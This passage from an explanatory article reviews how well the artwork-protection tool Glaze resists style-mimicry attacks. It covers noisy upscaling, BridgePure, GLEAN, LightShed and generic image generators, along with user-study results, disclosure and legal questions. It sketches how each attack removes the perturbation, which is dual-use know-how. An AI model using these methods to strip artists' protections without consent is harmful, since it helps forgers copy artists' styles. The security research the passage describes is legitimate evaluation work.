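With noisy upscaling, the combined success rate ranged from 21% for one contemporary artist to 56% for another. Hönig and colleagues found that robust mimicry did worst for artists whose styles ordinary mimicry already copied poorly. The artist with the 21% rate was one of them, so the low rate may be due more to a style that is hard for Stable Diffusion to copy than to Glaze.

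The Glaze Project also reported large differences between artists. It found that noisy upscaling weakened Glaze most on pictures with clear colors and little texture, especially in styles that base models have learned well, such as anime. In 2023 the team had found that IMPRESS worked poorly on smooth surfaces. The two findings are compatible, because an upscaler can easily redraw a plain area that IMPRESS would have to restore exactly. But they mean that resistance to one attack is a poor guide to resistance to another.

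Artists cannot check how well Glaze protects their own style, so an average of 40% is little help to any one of them. Ten artists are also too few to show reliably which styles are safe, and Hönig and colleagues said a larger study would help.

### Does noisy upscaling destroy the style?

The Glaze Project's main technical objection was that noisy upscaling removes the artist's style along with the protection. It compared the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and having an image generator fill the holes. The generator replaces the artist's pixels with its own, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the original detail. The team said faces, textured art and high-contrast work suffered most.

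If this were generally true, noisy upscaling should not have made the imitations more faithful, but the average success rate for style rose from 30.8% to 41.6%. Hönig and colleagues had told judges to ignore quality when assessing style. They also applied the method to unprotected works by six of the artists and asked judges to compare the results with the originals. Judges preferred the processed picture 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. This suggests that the method does little visible damage, although the researchers tested only two pictures per artist and did not look separately at faces or heavily textured work.

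The results for individual artists are compatible with a narrower version of the objection. For the printmaker Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva, the success rate for quality fell from 42% to 34% after noisy upscaling, while the rate for style rose from 26% to 44%. For Munch, quality fell from 40% to 38%. The drops in quality were only four votes and one vote out of 50, so they may be chance, but they fit the team's view that the attack harms some kinds of art more than others.

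Some of the damage that the team first reported came from its own version of the noisy upscaler, which it had written for its initial tests. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added new results and acknowledged in an update that this code produced better images. It still said that the effect varied widely between styles, and again supported this with sample images rather than ratings. On the University of Chicago page, the team mentions "concerns about their methodology" for IMPRESS but lists none for the study by Hönig and colleagues.

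## Updates, disclosure and the secret source code

Hönig and colleagues ran their user study on Glaze 1.1.1, which the Glaze team has since withdrawn. The team has released versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, but nobody appears to have tested them as thoroughly. The evidence on these later versions consists mostly of sample pictures, often from a single artist.

### Glaze 2.0

The team released Glaze 2.0 in the spring of 2024. Zhao told VentureBeat that it ran nearly twice as fast as version 1.1 and caused "more disruptive artifacts" in imitations. The team also claimed that it worked better against Stable Diffusion XL, a newer base model, and on smooth-surfaced art such as anime and cartoons. The team stopped offering the old version because, Zhao said, the new one "should be better than Glaze 1 in every way".

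Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 at its strongest setting on the work of Stas Voloshin, who draws in a cartoon style and so should have benefited from the update. The perturbation was more visible than before and covered the whole picture. Noisy upscaling still removed it, and the researchers called the resulting mimicry "almost perfect". They did not repeat their user study, so readers can judge the result only from the sample pictures.

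The Glaze Project gave a milder account in its own note on the attack, writing that noisy upscaling had "significant impact" on version 1 and "some impact" on 2.0. Both accounts could be accurate, since the team also found that flat, clear-colored art like Voloshin's is affected most. The test is strong evidence against the claim about cartoons, at least for one artist, but it provides little evidence about textured painting.

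### Glaze 2.1 and the promised stronger update

The team released Glaze 2.1 on the day it published that note. It described the changes as "short term tweaks" to make 2.0 more resistant to noisy upscaling, but did not say what they were. As evidence, it posted samples of detailed photographs, heavily textured art, and art with smooth gradients or flat colors, but gave no ratings or success rates.

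Hönig and colleagues accepted in the final version of their paper that Glaze 2.1 "protects against the specific attacks we describe here", but they reported no tests of it.

The team also said in the note that it was planning "an even stronger update against similar types of attacks". In September 2026, more than two years later, there was no such update on the Glaze Project's home page. The newest version was 2.2 for Windows, and the only improvement listed was support for Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards. The team may have strengthened the protection without announcing it, but artists would have no way of knowing.

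### Independent tests of version 2.1

In *BridgePure* (2024), Wang, Lu and colleagues tested Glaze 2.1 on Voloshin's paintings with his consent. They assumed the forger also has five or ten of the artist's unprotected pictures, such as work posted before Glaze existed or photographs taken at a gallery.

The forger runs these originals through Glaze. If $x$ is an original and $\mathcal{P}$ stands for Glaze, this produces pairs $(x, \mathcal{P}(x))$ that show exactly what the program changes. The forger then trains a diffusion bridge model, a type of generator that learns to turn one set of pictures into another, to run the process backwards:

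$$\mathcal{P}^{-1}(\mathcal{P}(x)) \approx x$$

Ten pairs are very few for training, so the researchers cropped them at random to make 1,000. The trained model can clean glazed pictures whose originals the forger has never seen.

Wang and colleagues glazed 20 paintings at the high setting and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. The imitations were full of irregular patterns, so Glaze had a clear effect when the forger took no countermeasures. When the researchers cleaned the paintings with BridgePure before fine-tuning, the patterns disappeared from the imitations.

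They also tried noisy upscaling on the glazed paintings and found that it left visible patterns. This is weak outside support for the team's claim about 2.1, because the samples came from one artist and the researchers had an interest in showing that rival methods did worse than theirs.

BridgePure mainly threatens established artists, who usually have unglazed work in circulation. A forger with ten originals could fine-tune on those alone, but BridgePure also makes the artist's later, protected work usable for training. It takes more effort than noisy upscaling. Wang and colleagues trained the model for Voloshin's art on four Nvidia A100s, which are expensive data-center processors. Once the model is trained, cleaning each additional picture takes little effort.

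Kim and Woo (2024), in *GLEAN*, did not use the artist's originals. They generated 120,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, glazed them with several versions of the program, including 2.1, and trained a network on 100,000 of them to predict the perturbation. The network cleans a picture by subtracting the perturbation it predicts. Kim and Woo chose a network design suited to regular patterns because Glaze often leaves ripples in areas of flat color.

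Twenty volunteers compared imitations of Gustave Doré, Rembrandt and Van Gogh. On average, they preferred the imitation based on original art 45% of the time, the one based on cleaned art 40% and the one based on glazed art 15%. The network therefore seems to have undone most of the damage. But base models can already imitate these famous painters, and Kim and Woo did not say which version of Glaze they used on the test pictures. They also noticed that the network sometimes removed wrinkles and paint texture as if they were part of the perturbation.

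### LightShed

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented LightShed, the best-known attack since noisy upscaling, at the USENIX Security conference. They work at the University of Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio. Like GLEAN, LightShed learns from examples that its inventors made with the public tools.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain the steps. A neural network takes in a picture $x$, suppresses its subject matter and outputs an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat{\delta}$. The program then calculates the estimate's Shannon entropy, a measure of how much information it contains. An unaltered picture should produce an almost blank estimate with little entropy. If the entropy is above a set threshold, LightShed treats the picture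 as protected and subtracts the estimate:

$$x_{clean} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

Foerster and colleagues reported that LightShed caught 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade and never flagged an unaltered one. They say in their abstract that the method also works against Glaze, but they give no figure for Glaze and name no version. The removal result on their LightShed page is also for Nightshade, although they conclude there that neither tool can reliably stop AI models from training on protected pictures.

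Even with a detection rate for Glaze, researchers could show that LightShed defeats Glaze only by fine-tuning a generator on the cleaned pictures and asking people whether it had learned the artist's style.

Martin and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, ran LightShed on pictures altered with both tools to find out why it can recognize them. They found that the perturbations follow the shapes in each picture and have a regular structure, which makes them hard to see but easy for software to detect. Putting a picture through both tools, one after the other, as an artist might do for extra safety, made detection easier.

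On its page explaining the program, the Glaze Project says that an attacker would need to know the exact "dimension" in which Glaze works, and that this differs for each artwork. But Foerster said in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* (2025) that the same process produces these differences, so a network can learn it from examples. According to the article, a perturbation random enough to stop LightShed could make the picture unrecognizable to people.

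### Ordinary image generators as purifiers

Newer generators may make specialized attacks unnecessary. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave protected pictures to ordinary generators with a prompt such as "Denoise this image". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and four open models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, without adapting any of them to a particular protection tool.

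The open models add noise to a condensed form of the picture and then redraw it, much as noisy upscaling does. A strength setting controls how much noise they add. More noise destroys more of the perturbation but may also change the picture. Across eight case studies, larger and newer models generally removed protections better. The method also beat the specialized attacks the researchers compared it with, including noisy upscaling and LightShed.

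Pleimling and colleagues' user study on art tested Mist, one of the tools that Hönig and colleagues had examined, so it does not show how well the method works against Glaze. But their work suggests that updating Glaze will get harder. The Glaze team would have to keep up with every new image generator as well as with people trying to break its program, because a new model can defeat a protection without its developers intending it, as MagFace did with Fawkes. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design perturbations that would survive their method, using two protection schemes, and failed both times.

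### The website's list of attacks

In July 2026 the Glaze Project's explanatory page still listed only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks. It did not mention GLEAN, BridgePure or LightShed.

The team could reasonably leave out attacks that researchers have tested only on other tools. It could also argue that GLEAN offers little evidence. Leaving out LightShed is harder to excuse, since its inventors presented it at the conference where the Glaze paper had appeared two years earlier. The team does not appear to have published a reply to any of the three. Its 2024 note promised to "do our best to be transparent with artists" about the risks, and an out-of-date list falls short of that.

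The page also still carried the assurance that adding noise does not break Glaze. It is misleading but defensible if taken literally, because noise alone helped the forger only slightly in the tests of version 1.1.1.

### How attackers and makers dealt with each other

Researchers who find a weakness in a security tool usually tell its makers before the public, so that the makers have time to prepare an update. This practice is known as responsible disclosure. Most of the researchers who attacked Glaze say they contacted the team.

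| Attack | Contact with the Glaze team | The team's public response |
|---|---|---|
| IMPRESS | Shared the paper and code | Published a critique with its own tests |
| Noisy upscaling | Shared the findings before publication, and later the code | Thanked the researchers, published an analysis and released 2.1 |
| GLEAN | Wrote several times and got no answer, according to Kim and Woo | None found |
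| LightShed | Alerted the makers, according to co-author Phillip Rieger | None found |

Kim and Woo said they would not publish their code until the team replied. The LightShed researchers share theirs only on request and only for research. Rieger told Fast Company Middle East that they were "playing nice", unlike people who would use such a method without telling anyone.

Disclosing a flaw in Glaze does less good than disclosing one in most other software, because an update cannot protect copies of artwork that forgers have already saved.

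The team publicly thanked the four researchers behind noisy upscaling and praised them for "rigorously testing Glaze". But in leaked messages from Discord, a chat service, Zhao disparaged Carlini, one of the four. Zhao said people had taken the messages out of context. In June 2024 Carlini published "Why I Attack", an essay about his motives for security research, according to Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*.

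Carlini and his co-authors also defended their work in the paper itself, saying they wanted to help artists decide how to protect their art and business. They pointed out that Glaze makes published pictures look worse. They had not tried to find the best way to copy a style. Their most successful method used techniques older than Glaze, so forgers might have been using it from the start.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that they helped forgers. A skilled forger could have worked out noisy upscaling independently, but publication brought it to people who would never have thought of it. But if the researchers had kept quiet, artists would have gone on posting work with more trust in version 2.0 than it deserved. Artists can act on a warning only before they post their work, which is a strong reason to give it early.

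### Should the code stay secret?

The Glaze team offers the program free but keeps the source code closed "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". With the code, an attacker could see how Glaze calculates its changes and look for the quickest way to reverse them. The attacker could also run the code on many computers at once to produce training examples.

Kim and Woo's experience suggests that secrecy slows attackers down. Glaze runs only on Windows and Mac computers, and Kim and Woo could not operate it with typed commands, as a typical research cluster requires. They estimated that glazing a large collection of human paintings would take four to seven months on one graphics card, so they used small AI-generated pictures instead. They asked the Glaze team for a cloud version but received no reply.

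Keeping the code secret has not stopped researchers from attacking Glaze, however. Hönig and colleagues asked for the code, but the Glaze team was unable to share it, so they used the Windows program without knowing its inner workings. Noisy upscaling does not require that knowledge, and it worked almost as well against Glaze as against Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, whose code is public. The average success rates for style were 41.6%, 44.2% and 44.0% respectively. BridgePure, GLEAN and LightShed need only pictures from before and after protection, which anyone who downloads Glaze can make.

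Security engineers generally assume that an attacker will learn how a system works, so the only secret they rely on is a key. An encryption method, for example, can be public because nobody can read an encrypted file without the key. Glaze has no such key. Its random choice of target style comes closest, but a forger can remove the perturbation without knowing which style the program chose.

Closed code also makes Glaze harder to evaluate. Cao and colleagues had to test IMPRESS on their own, weaker version of the program. Outsiders cannot tell what changed in version 2.1 or whether a weak result comes from the method or a setting. Artists, who have the most at stake, have to trust sample pictures that the makers chose.

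Wang and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, in which protection services would check that users own the pictures they upload, making it harder for forgers to produce matching pairs. But Glaze runs on the artist's own computer and sends no art to the team, which many artists probably value. The invitation-only WebGlaze could check ownership more easily, although the checks would achieve little while anyone can download the ordinary program.

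The team could keep the code from the public and still let selected researchers test it under an agreement. A version that runs on research computers would allow larger studies of Glaze 2.1 and 2.2, with more artists and proper ratings. The LightShed researchers already share their code this way. The code could leak, but the attacks published so far suggest that secrecy delays attackers only a little.

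### Could removing Glaze be illegal?

The Glaze team has suggested that US law might give artists further protection. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. If Glaze counted as such a measure, purifying a glazed picture without permission could be illegal even if the forger never published an imitation.

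It is an open question whether Glaze counts as an access control under Section 1201. Anyone can view or copy a glazed picture without a password or special software, so it is hard to argue that Glaze controls access. Another part of Section 1201 covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies. That part bans supplying tools to get around these measures, but not the act of getting around them. It might apply to someone who distributes a program for removing Glaze, but a court would first have to decide that Glaze restricts one of those rights.

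Glaze protects an artist's style, but copyright covers particular works and not style, as the University of Cambridge noted in its announcement of LightShed. An artist could reply that a forger has to copy whole pictures to fine-tune a model, and that Glaze exists to discourage this. A defendant could answer that Glaze leaves the copying as easy as before and only makes the copies less useful.

Even a favorable ruling would help mainly against companies and websites that artists can identify and sue. It could also affect researchers who test Glaze. Section 1201's exceptions for encryption research and security testing are narrow, so a researcher might hesitate to publish attack code if a court could treat it as an illegal tool.
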